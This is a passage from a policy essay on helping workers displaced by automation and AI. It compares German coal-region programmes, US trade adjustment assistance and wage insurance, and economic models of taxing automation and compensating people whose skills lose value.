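| Lignite regions, budget to 2038 | €40 billion ÷ 20,000 | €2 million |
| The same, counting indirect jobs | €40 billion ÷ 60,000 | €667,000 |
| All coal regions, paid by end of 2024 | €2.2 billion ÷ 20,000 | €110,000 |

The figures are approximate because the job counts come from different years and define the industry slightly differently. The payments to RWE and LEAG also include some support for employees. Even so, the regional budget per direct worker is about thirteen times the average loss of a miner whose job ends in 2038. Paying all 20,000 direct workers €150,000 each would have cost €3 billion. Local governments and other residents, such as hairdressers and schoolchildren, would have got nothing from that, which is the best reason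 for spending on places as well as people.

### The EU's Just Transition Fund

The European Union created its own fund for such regions in 2021, with €17.5 billion in 2018 prices. To get money, a member state must submit a plan for each region's move away from fossil fuels or heavily polluting industry. The fund pays for retraining, help with job searches, small businesses and the clean-up of old sites. The EU's coal mines and coal power stations employed about 238,000 people in 2018, so the fund comes to about €74,000 per coal job, or somewhat less because peat, oil shale and heavy industry regions also qualify. Germany counts its share as part of the money for its coal regions, so adding the two totals would count that share twice.

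There seems to be no estimate yet of the fund's effect on jobs or pay. The closest evidence is a 2022 report by the European Court of Auditors on the EU money that coal regions had received earlier. The auditors found that this money had done little for employment or for the move away from coal, and warned that the new fund could also be spent without a transition taking place. The deadline is also a problem. More than half of the fund came from the EU's pandemic recovery package, and regions have only until the end of 2026 to spend that part. Germany's experience suggests that projects a region can finish that quickly would seldom change its economy.

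### Trade Adjustment Assistance

In 1962 the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for workers displaced by imports. Laid-off workers petitioned the Department of Labor as a group, and if an investigator agreed that foreign trade had contributed to the layoffs, the government paid for their training and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. The programme stopped accepting new groups in July 2022, when Congress let its authorisation lapse.

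Evaluations of US Trade Adjustment Assistance disagree. A 2012 evaluation by Mathematica, a research firm, found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year after losing their jobs than similar workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. But people who chose two years of training may have had worse prospects to begin with, in ways the data did not record.

Benjamin Hyman found a way round this in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Petitions went to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved more of them than others, so two similar groups of workers could get different answers because of who had read their petition. Using census records of about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that approval raised earnings by a total of around $50,000 over ten years. Approved workers were more likely to have a job and earned more in it, and in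 the hardest-hit regions they were more likely to change industry or move away. The yearly gain shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year.

Hyman's design deals better with the differences between people who seek training and people who do not, so his estimate deserves more weight. A gain of $50,000 would have made up 30% to 60% of what a mass layoff costs the 45-year-old on $60,000, since her loss was $84,000 in good times and $168,000 in bad ones. (The workers in the two studies were not the same, so this is only a rough comparison.)

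The programme's larger failing was that it reached so few people. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated in 2013 that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised government payments to a region by about $58 per adult, mostly through medical, disability and retirement benefits. TAA supplied about 23 cents of that. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) notes that politicians and experts debated the risks of earlier dislocations but did not fully foresee them. According to the Economic Security Project's summary, Jacob Leibenluft concludes from the programme that help should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers decide how to use it.

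### Wage insurance

TAA also contained a small wage insurance scheme. If a displaced worker aged 50 or over took a new job that paid less than $50,000 a year, the government paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A machinist who had earned $44,000 and took a job at $36,000 would get $4,000 a year. The scheme made a lower-paid job more acceptable, and because payments stopped after two years, it rewarded people for taking one soon.

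Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The two groups were otherwise nearly identical, but only the older one could claim the insurance straight away. They report on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, that eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, an effect that faded to zero after four. It also raised earnings over four years by more than $18,000, or 26%, not counting the subsidy itself. This implies that workers without the insurance earned only about $69,000 over the four years, or roughly $17,000 a year, compared with about $45,000 a year before they lost their jobs. Many of them must have been out of work for a long time, and the insurance helped mainly by shortening that time. The researchers calculate that the scheme paid for itself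 through higher tax receipts and lower unemployment benefits.

A Canadian trial in the 1990s had a weaker result. Researchers offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment by about 4 percentage points, and the effect did not last. Some of the American gain may also have come at the expense of other applicants for the same jobs, and comparing 49-year-olds with 50-year-olds cannot show whether it did.

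Wage insurance is much better at getting people back to work than at replacing what they have lost. Suppose our 45-year-old's pay falls permanently from $60,000 to $45,000, which costs her $223,000. She would be too young to claim under the American rules, but if she were eligible she would get $10,000, about 4% of her loss. The German proposal would pay her the full $15,000 difference for five years, worth about $69,000 at a 3% discount rate, or 31% of her loss. In the German simulation, the payments bring the total loss close to zero, but this seems to be partly because many miners have fewer years left to work than she does.

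### When retraining works

Politicians of all parties like retraining, but its record is uneven. The most relevant large American trial covered public job centres in 28 areas in the early 2010s. Mathematica randomly assigned jobseekers to basic services, to basic services and personal help from an adviser, or to both of these and funding for training. Over the next 30 months, people with access to training money earned no more than those who had only the adviser. The adviser did raise earnings. (Some people without the funding paid for training in other ways, so the trial tests the funding more than the training.)

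What people study seems to matter a great deal. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed displaced workers in Washington State who went to community colleges. A year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Technical, mathematical and scientific courses produced most of the gain, and other courses little or none.

Programmes that train people for a particular local industry have done best. They screen applicants, teach skills that employers in that industry have asked for, and help with problems such as transport and childcare. Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of four of these programmes in the United States and found that earnings rose by between a tenth and two fifths. However, the trainees were mostly low-paid workers rather than mid-career professionals, and the programmes turned many people away during screening.

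The best evidence about people whose skills have lost their value may come from Danish work accidents. Humlum, Munch and Plato studied manual workers whose injuries left them unable to do physical work. Some had vocational qualifications that gave them access to a degree course, and others with similar injuries did not. Those who took a degree earned about 25% more than before the accident, while those who could not often ended up on disability benefits. The researchers estimate that the state recovered four times what it spent on the degrees, and that middle-aged workers retrain much less than they should.

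These results do not transfer easily to workers displaced by AI. The Danish workers moved from physical work into office work, and Washington's best courses were technical, but AI is now reducing the value of some office and technical skills. An insurance clerk would have to go the other way, towards nursing or a trade, where fewer of her skills would carry over. Advisers also find it hard to know which skills will keep their value. A course that taught programming in 2021, when employers were asking for it, would have followed good practice and might still have left its graduates with skills that were losing value.

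### What people proposed in 2026

American politicians had few plans for AI's effect on jobs until this year, when they proposed many. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the proposals into four groups. The evidence column comes from the programmes above.

| Group | Purpose | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow automation to buy time | An Illinois law against replacing community college teachers with AI | German miners lose €1.5 billion if mining ends in 2038 and €4.2 billion if it ends at once |
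| Steers | Influence what workers and employers choose | Recruiting people into nursing and the building trades | Trials of training for one industry |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm | Wage insurance, a legal right to retraining | TAA and its wage insurance |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work | A shorter working week, a public wealth fund | Small trials of a four-day week |

Most of the detailed plans are buffers, because they build on programmes that already exist. Ordinary unemployment insurance is a weak base for them. In Florida it pays at most $275 a week, usually for 12 weeks, or $3,300 in total. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 did not rise along with unemployment, a sign that many people who lose their jobs do not get benefits. AI Frontiers adds that freelancers and gig workers do not pay in and cannot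 expect benefits, so freelance writers, whose pay fell within months of ChatGPT's release, would be among the last to get help.

Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* starts with modernising training, because the centrist think tank considers skills the strongest defence against technological disruption. Other proposals include wage insurance. Anthropic published a framework in June with measures for different degrees of disruption, which for milder cases include wage insurance, training grants and looser occupational licensing, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*. Anthropic sells AI and would presumably prefer help for displaced workers to limits on automation. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes AI Adjustment Insurance, which would give people displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A second tier, an income guarantee, would take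 over if jobs became permanently scarce.

Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out a costed plan to protect workers. The cost of any such insurance depends mostly on who can claim. Suppose 1.5 million Americans a year lose a job they have held for some time, and half of them take new jobs that pay $12,000 a year less on average. Covering half of that loss for two years would cost $12,000 a person, or $9 billion a year. If only people who lost their jobs to AI could claim, and they were a tenth of the total, the cost would fall to $900 million a year, but officials would have to decide whether AI caused each job loss. Starting payments only when national unemployment rose would avoid that, but payments probably wouldn't have started in 2026, when the shortfall in young people's employment did not show up in the overall figures.

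Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run jobless benefits and retraining, which would also give workers a reason to join. Unions in Sweden and Denmark already run unemployment funds, and union membership there is high. In the United States, Brookings notes, unions represent under 6% of private-sector workers, and the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionised. American unions would first have to build a system for providing benefits and retraining.

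Portable accounts would tie support to the worker instead of the job. Leadership Now Project's *AI and the Workforce* (2026) recommends updating benefits so that workers can take them from one employer to the next. France already has training accounts, which give most employees €500 a year to spend on courses, up to a total of €5,000. Workers keep the balance when they change jobs, and they can use it quickly without proving why they need it. But €5,000 will not pay for a nursing degree and two years of living costs, and the state gives the same amount to an engineer with a secure job as to a clerk whose job is at risk.

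Employers can also pay into a common fund. Swedish employers and unions have run "job security councils" since the 1970s, financed by an employer levy of about 0.3% of payroll, which would be $180 a year for someone earning $60,000. An adviser from the council starts work as soon as an employee gets notice, often months before the job ends. Most clients find a new job within a year, though that does not show how many would have found one without the council's help. The most similar new American project is RAISE US, a non-profit led by Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million for education and training, is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and has Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic among its partners.

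Solon and Gramm, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute, say that earlier programmes "have done little to benefit those making the transition" and raised costs for everyone else. The job centre trial supports their claim about training vouchers, but the results for wage insurance and industry-specific training do not. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. This argument is convincing for programmes that would be worth having whatever the pace of AI, but much less so for expensive ones that depend on predicting who will lose out.

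### Four conditions that held for coal

The German programmes were helped by known closure dates, a short list of sites, a small workforce and a clear cause for the job losses. Most occupations affected by AI have none of these advantages. No law sets the date when firms will stop employing claims handlers, who work in every city, and employers disagree about what caused a layoff.

The biggest difference is the number of workers. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* puts about 20 million Americans in the office, administrative and business occupations most exposed to automation, a thousand times as many as worked in German lignite. Germany has budgeted €2 million per job for its lignite regions, and a similar package for these Americans would cost €40 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Exposed workers will not necessarily lose their jobs, so a fairer test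 uses the 6.1 million Americans whom Manning and colleagues identify as both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. If one in five of them lost their jobs, 1.2 million people would need help. Early retirement at €160,000 each would cost about €195 billion. Wage insurance under the old American rules would cost at most $12 billion, and RAISE US has about $400 per person.

| Programme | Known date | Few sites | Small workforce | Clear cause |
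|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to owners | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Early retirement | Helpful | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Regional investment | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Wage insurance for any layoff | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Industry-specific training | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
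| Employer-funded councils | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Payments to owners would be the hardest measure to apply to AI automation. RWE and LEAG could negotiate because a government had ordered them to close, whereas Chegg lost its customers to a competitor and has nobody to claim compensation from. Whether anyone owes compensation in such a case is a separate question. Eligibility for early retirement depends on why the job ended, and a German coal company must certify that the coal exit law was the cause. If an American insurer had to certify the same about AI, it could get public money for its staff by saying yes, so the zeros on New York's layoff form would probably turn into thousands under such a scheme. Regional investment needs a long warning, because a road or research institute that takes ten years to build comes too late for a town whose main employer automates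 in two.

Programmes that base help only on whether someone has lost a job and what the next one pays avoid these problems. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for general help because nobody knows which workers AI will affect. General help also reaches people who lose jobs indirectly, such as a hairdresser who loses customers when a nearby insurance office cuts staff. It costs more because it also pays many people whose layoffs have nothing to do with AI.

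Coal-style programmes could still work in a few places. A state government that automates its benefits office sets the date, knows which building and clerks will be affected, and can be sure that automation caused the job losses. AT&T was in a similar position when it automated telephone exchanges in the 1920s, because it planned each changeover two or three years ahead. Public employers in towns such as Frankfort could copy the German job swap at little cost, letting older clerks in any department retire and giving their posts to younger clerks from the automated office.

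Even the programmes at the bottom of the table need other employers to be hiring, a requirement that coal met easily. Wage insurance tops up pay in a new job, so it does not help someone who cannot find one. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research in which up to 90% of job losses from automation happened in the first year of a recession, when vacancies are scarcest. It also praises Germany's short-time work scheme, which pays part of the wages of employees on reduced hours and helped keep unemployment from rising in the 2008 financial crisis. The scheme suits a temporary fall in demand, but it only postpones layoffs if AI has taken over the work permanently.

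No one has tested any of these programmes on workers displaced by AI, and the American estimate for wage insurance applies to people around 50 who lost their jobs to trade. States could find out fairly cheaply whether the estimate holds for younger office workers. If RAISE US spent a tenth of its money on wage insurance, at $10,000 per person, it could cover 5,000 laid-off clerks in its four states. It could choose them by lottery from all applicants and compare their earnings with those of the applicants who were not chosen.

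## Should automation be slowed, or its losers compensated?

A carbon tax strands a coal plant to stop a harm that the price of its electricity doesn't include. Suppose that for each megawatt-hour, the plant earns $25, as in the earlier example, and emits a tonne of carbon dioxide that does $100 of damage to people who neither own the plant nor buy its power. Each megawatt-hour then makes the world $75 poorer, so closing the plant is a net gain even though its owner loses.

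Automation usually strands a skill because something cheaper can replace it. Suppose an insurer replaces a claims handler who earns $60,000 a year with software that costs $20,000 a year, and she finds another job at $45,000. She loses $15,000 a year and the insurer or its customers gain $40,000, for a net gain of $25,000. Economists call her loss a pecuniary externality, an effect on other people that works entirely through prices, in this case the price of her work. A bakery suffers the same kind of loss when a second one opens on its street, and few governments would tax the second bakery for it.

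The two cases overlap. A miner's lost pay is also a pecuniary loss, and cheap solar panels can strand a coal plant without any climate policy. But only the carbon case involves a harm that would justify action even if nobody's pay changed.

The usual economic argument for leaving pecuniary externalities alone assumes that the losers could have protected themselves. On that assumption, the claims handler could have bought insurance against automation, borrowed against her future pay while she retrained, or moved quickly to other work. If workers can't do these things, a dollar she loses may matter more than a dollar someone else gains, and the insurer has no reason to take that into account.

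### Four models of a tax on automation

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) show in *Inefficient Automation* that automation can go too fast even for a government that is indifferent to inequality. Displaced workers in their model wait for a chance to change occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and are 18% less productive when they start the new one. Their pay falls and then partly recovers, so they want to borrow in the meantime but cannot. The result requires both the delay in changing occupation and the limit on borrowing. If workers could change occupation immediately, their loss would be permanent and a loan would not help. If they could borrow freely, they could spread the loss over the rest of their lives.

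The inefficiency comes from timing. A company automates until its last project just breaks even at the market interest rate. At a 4% rate, that project gives up $1 now for $1.04 next year. Much of the gain from automation comes late, after displaced workers have moved to jobs where they produce more. A worker who can spend $30,000 this year and $50,000 next year would need roughly $1.70 next year to make up for losing $1 now (if an extra 1% of spending is worth the same to her at any income, as the model assumes). The company's last few projects therefore harm her more than they benefit anyone else.

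Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, have a more familiar motive. Their workers are equally well off until a machine arrives that can do some of their jobs, and the government wants to cushion the unlucky ones. Employers in a disrupted occupation will pay a worker no more than the machine costs, so her wage is

$$w = \frac{1+\tau}{A}$$

where *A* is the amount of work that a dollar spent on machines buys and τ is the tax on them. If a machine does a year's work for $40,000, a 10% tax lets the worker earn $44,000. In their estimates, workers left routine jobs at only 2.7% a year, which means that about three-quarters of them were still there after ten years and half after twenty-five.

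*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) starts from the fact that a tax office sees what people earn but not what they could earn. Suppose a clerk makes $25 an hour, a programmer makes $100, and the government tops up the income of anyone who earns $1,000 a week. The clerk qualifies by working forty hours, but the programmer could qualify by working only ten. A robot tax narrows the gap between their wages. If it moved them to $30 and $96, the clerk would earn $1,200 in forty hours, and the programmer would have to work twelve and a half hours to earn the same. She would then have less reason to cut her hours to get the top-up, so the government could afford to make it more generous.

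*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) uses the same logic with fewer assumptions about how production works. Its formula depends mainly on how robots change pay at each point of the wage distribution relative to the points next to it. The best tax would be zero if robots cut everybody's pay by the same percentage, or if the government could give any sum to any person without side effects.

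The table shows the tax that each model recommends.

| | At the start | Later | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | 5% | Peaks near 7% after a decade, gone by year 25 | Routine work in the United States since 1980 |
| Lehr and Restrepo | 7.5% to 10% for ten years | Fades, to 1% after 35 years in the fastest case | Routine work in the United States since 1985 |
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1% for ten years | 2.2%, then 0.6%, then zero after thirty years | Falling robot costs from 2018 |
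| Costinot and Werning | 4.3% | Shrinks as robots get cheaper | Industrial robots, 1990 to 2007 |

The last figure ranges from 3.8% to 6.4% under other assumptions. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), MIT's news article about the study, gives a lower range of 1% to 3.7%.

Three of the four taxes fade for much the same reason. The people worth protecting are those who chose their occupation before it was automated and can't easily switch. Every year some of them retire or change occupation, so the tax protects fewer people while still discouraging useful machines. Young people who have not yet trained can respond to low pay by learning something else, and a permanent tax would weaken their reason to do so.

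The tax brings a modest gain in Beraja and Zorzi's calculation, raising overall welfare by 0.20%. Automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to reach its halfway point. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more spending, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Wage supplements that gave the first group the same gain would cost about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. Trade Adjustment Assistance, at its 2022 budget, would have cost one-fortieth of that total over the same horizon.

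None of this is an argument for slowing technology itself. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower progress, even with no tax in place, because delaying technology has different effects from taxing it. A 10% tax stops only the projects that would have saved less than 10%, and the government can share out the revenue. If the machine itself costs 10% more to build, every project that goes ahead wastes the extra money. Costinot and Werning (2018) had already concluded, in an earlier version of their paper, that technological progress is always welcome even when a government has few tax instruments. People who want to pause AI development for safety reasons usually make a different argument.

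### From robots to AI

Industrial robots mostly lowered the pay of people who already earned less than average. AI may do the opposite, which would reverse the redistribution argument. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, assume that AI replaces cognitive work more easily than manual work, so that more AI narrows the gap between a lawyer's pay and a cleaner's. In their model, a government that wants to help the cleaner should subsidise AI. It should switch to a tax only when cognitive pay has fallen so far that cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. A universal basic income does not change either result. The paper gives no date or tax rate for the switch, but it shows that the 5% from the robot studies cannot simply be applied to AI.

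The borrowing argument is also weaker for the best-paid workers. Beraja and Zorzi point out that language-processing AI tends to affect skilled people who can borrow more easily than a factory worker or a cashier. The argument still applies to the clerks and secretaries whom Manning's group found to be highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. The speed of change also matters, since Beraja and Zorzi found in numerical experiments that a tax brought larger gains when the pay gap opened faster than it had in their data. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) concludes that workers change jobs too slowly for the labour market to absorb rapid advances in AI well.

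One cost of fast adoption does resemble pollution. In Levy Yeyati's model of the retraining queue, each newly displaced worker makes everyone else wait longer, which harms them directly rather than through prices. At the peak of a slow transition, one more displaced worker costs the others 1.29 years of average pay, compared with 0.46 five years later. At $60,000 a year, displacing the worker at the peak costs the others about $50,000 more. A company that gains $30,000 by automating the job at the peak instead of five years later will go ahead, though others lose more than it gains.

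Levy Yeyati then compares an adoption that takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% with one that takes 4.4 years. The faster one raises the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force from 8% to 26%. Faster adoption is worthwhile only if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or by 12% if free time after leaving work is given no value. More training places would also shorten the queue for retraining, and with the largest capacity he considers, the 7.2% threshold falls to 3.4%. Expanding training would therefore remove part of the case for slowing AI.

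Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that companies that automate also reduce one another's sales. If AI can do a $60,000 worker's job for $18,000, her employer saves $42,000 by replacing her. With the paper's illustrative figures, she replaces 30% of her lost income and used to spend half of every dollar on the industry's products, so the industry loses $21,000 in sales. If ten equal companies share the market, her employer bears only $2,100 of that loss. It will therefore automate her job if the switch costs less than $39,900, but the ten companies together would gain only if it costs less than $21,000. As a result, each company automates almost twice as many jobs as would be best for the group. Only a tax on each automated task corrects this, since capital taxes and basic income leave the incentive unchanged.

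That conclusion depends on what the basic model leaves out. In the model, the industry's output does not shrink, so lower spending reduces the price instead, and buyers who kept their incomes get the same goods for less. The calculation counts profits and wages but not what those buyers save. A central bank could also remove much of the problem by keeping total spending up, as the debate over the Citrini memo suggested.

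One argument for intervention would still hold after the current generation retires. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an economy in which the most skilled experts automate junior tasks and hire fewer novices, who end up learning from less skilled people. Automation can then lower welfare in the long run even though output rises at first. Each new cohort would bear this loss, so a temporary tax would not fix it. Paying experts to train novices would be a more direct remedy.

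### What slowing down would cost

Suppose AI would raise the output of a $30 trillion economy by 5%. Delaying the whole gain by a year would cost $1.5 trillion. Paying each of 1.2 million displaced clerks $223,000, the loss from a permanent 25% pay cut in the earlier example, would cost about $270 billion. A delay is therefore an expensive way to help them, and it only postpones their loss. A 5% tax costs much less than a general delay because it stops only the projects barely worth doing. But the case for such a tax comes from models in which the technology has small benefits. Spending per person in Beraja and Zorzi's economy rises by just 5.3% over forty years, and slowing AI would cost more if its benefits were larger than that.

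Customers would bear part of the cost of slowing automation. If software can draft a will for $50 when a solicitor charged $600, each customer saves $550, and some people who went without a will can now afford one. Many of these customers earn less than the solicitor, so a tax on automation heavy enough to protect her pay would take money from people poorer than she is.

It is also hard to say what the government should tax. An industrial robot is a machine with an invoice, whereas the same AI subscription may help a hospital read more scans and let an insurer dismiss its claims handlers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests a tax on companies' use of AI, because a higher tax on profits would hit AI and everything else alike. The paper's aim is partly to replace the payroll taxes that a company stops paying when software takes over a job. (Rebelo and colleagues reject that motive,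 since automation raises total tax revenue in their model.)

A tax on AI use would do little where AI is already very cheap. If software does a $60,000 job for $3,000, a 7% tax adds $210, which is too little to make any employer keep a worker. The tax would matter where AI has only a slight advantage over a worker, which is also where automation does the least good. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who think the American tax system encourages too much automation, argue that automating such tasks adds little productivity but still takes work from people. They find that lower taxes on labour would have raised employment much more than the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and 2018 did. Ending the tax advantages of machines is easier to defend than a new tax on AI because it doesn't require a definition of AI. Beraja and Zorzi would accept ending these advantages as a way to apply their result.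 They also mention charging companies higher payroll taxes after layoffs, though a company that stops hiring instead would avoid the charge.

Companies could also move the work abroad. An insurer that faces a tax on AI at home can buy claims handling from a foreign firm that runs the same software. The European Union is introducing a charge on the carbon in imported steel and cement to deal with the equivalent problem, but that charge is calculated from tonnes of carbon, and AI has no comparable unit. In one respect, countries can act alone more easily on automation than on carbon, because the benefit of a slower transition goes mostly to a country's own workers, while a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with the whole world. This is little help to a country like the Philippines, whose call centres sell to American companies that could automate the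 calls themselves if the Philippines taxed AI.

On balance, the evidence favors ending the tax advantages of automation, and perhaps adding a small temporary levy, over any serious attempt to hold AI back. In all four models, direct payments to the losers would work better than a tax if the government could target them, and AI should produce enough to pay for them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows in a model that a tax on workers whose pay rises because of AI can keep other workers at their old wage and still leave the taxed workers better off. This shows that a country can afford compensation, but not who deserves it.

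### What the utilities argued

American utilities made the most developed case that the owners of stranded assets deserve compensation. Regulators had required them to serve every customer in their area, approved their power stations and capped their profits. In return, the utilities said, the state had promised them a fair chance to recover their costs, and it could not open the market to competitors before they had done so. J. Gregory Sidak and Daniel Spulber made this argument most fully in *Deregulatory Takings and the Regulatory Contract* (1997), which treats the arrangement as a contract that the government had broken. They and others added that investors whom a government has cheated once will charge it more next time.

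Opponents replied that no such contract existed on paper and that shareholders had already collected payment for the risk, since utility shares had paid more than government bonds for decades. If investors in a $1 billion plant thought there was a 2% chance each year that competition would wipe out $400 million of its value, the fair price of that risk would be $8 million a year. Investors who have collected that amount have in effect sold insurance against the loss, so they can't ask to be reimbursed when it happens.

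The main dispute was whether they had collected it. A. Lawrence Kolbe, William Tye and Stewart Myers argued in *Regulatory Risk* (1993) that regulators set returns to match those of ordinary companies, whose shareholders can make unusually large gains as well as losses. Because a utility's profits were capped, its owners risked a large loss without a matching chance of a large gain, and a normal return did not compensate them for that. In 1989 the US Supreme Court had let Pennsylvania keep the cost of abandoned nuclear plants out of electricity prices, but warned that a state could not arbitrarily change methods so that investors took the losses from bad investments and missed the gains from good ones.

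Most states that opened their electricity markets to competition let utilities recover much of their stranded costs through a charge on customers' bills. This was as much a political settlement as a judgment that the utilities were owed compensation. The utilities' argument also depended on the government having changed the rules. In a 1945 case about the fares of a declining San Francisco streetcar company, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not restore value lost to economic forces. By that standard, a translator displaced by AI has no claim, because no regulator took away her customers.

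### A worker who followed public advice

Governments encourage people to train for particular work. In 2016 President Obama proposed spending $4 billion on computer science in American schools and called it a basic skill. A government-backed British poster that caused an outcry in 2020 suggested that a ballet dancer's next job could be "in cyber". Someone who took such advice and graduated in 2023 might reasonably feel she has a better claim to compensation than a power company.

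The programmer's legal case is weaker than the utilities'. Nobody ordered her to study programming, approved her costs or capped what she could earn, and the government's advice to study it was not a promise. Her moral case is stronger on the utilities' weakest point, which was that their shareholders could spread their risk and had probably received at least some payment for it. She could not spread hers, and she was not paid for it because hardly anyone had priced the danger when she enrolled. In that respect she was worse off than the teamsters. The government also benefits when its advice turns out well, because it collects perhaps 30% of the extra pay in tax.

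A displaced worker could fairly ask for less than she has lost. The utilities claimed the unrecovered cost of their plants, and the equivalent for a worker is the unrecovered cost of her training. Suppose her degree cost $100,000 in fees and lost pay, and she expected it to pay for itself over twenty years. If her skill loses its value after five years, $75,000 remains unrecovered. A student-loan write-off could cover some of that amount, which would be much easier to calculate than the present value of the career she would have had.

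Compensating people for training they took on bad advice would favour graduates. A secretary who learned her job at work has no fees to recover and followed nobody's advice, though she is likely to have less in savings and worse prospects than a graduate programmer. Compensation on this basis would therefore go to the wrong people if the purpose is to prevent hardship. Bad advice seems a better test for who should get student loan relief than for who should get income support.

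### When a rescue attracts people

Compensation creates a moral hazard, meaning people take more risk when someone else covers the loss. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that if the government compensates people for changes in the law, they will invest as though the law could never change. He saw little difference in this respect between losses from new laws and losses from the market.

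The same can happen with careers. In the earlier example of a threatened occupation, a 40% chance that pay would fall to $45,000 in mid-career forced employers to offer $63,750 instead of the $60,000 that a safe occupation paid. If the government promises to cover a share *c* of the $15,000 loss, the pay *w* that attracts people satisfies

$$w + 0.6w + 0.4\,(45{,}000 + 15{,}000\,c) = 120{,}000$$

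Covering half the loss lowers the required pay to $61,875, and covering all of it lowers the pay to $60,000, which removes the premium and young people's reason to avoid the occupation. Employers get cheaper labour at public expense, and more people are in the occupation when it collapses.

The risk that compensation will draw people into routine work is greatest among those who have not yet chosen an occupation. A 50-year-old bookkeeper did not choose her job because she expected compensation in 2026. The best policy in the model by Rebelo and colleagues therefore treats routine workers already in the labour force generously and offers less to those who choose routine work later.

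Such a policy is hard to keep to. In thirty years, the people who chose routine work despite the warning will be in trouble, and a government would want to help them too. Rebelo and colleagues call this a commitment problem, because at every later date the planner would do better by breaking the original plan. Young people who expect to be helped anyway will discount the warning. This is some reason to prefer help that falls well short of the loss, as the American wage insurance did. A programmer who knows she would get back only a few per cent of what she lost still has plenty of reason to choose carefully.

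The federal rule on stranded electricity costs dealt with the problem by covering only contracts signed before the day the commission published its proposal, so nobody could sign a bad contract afterwards and expect customers to pay for it. A scheme for AI could similarly cover only people who began their training before a fixed date, such as ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The date has to be in the past, because people would rush to enrol before a future one. But the government would need different dates for different professions, since translators had a warning in 2022 that accountants did not yet have, and each profession would have a reason to argue that its own warning came late.
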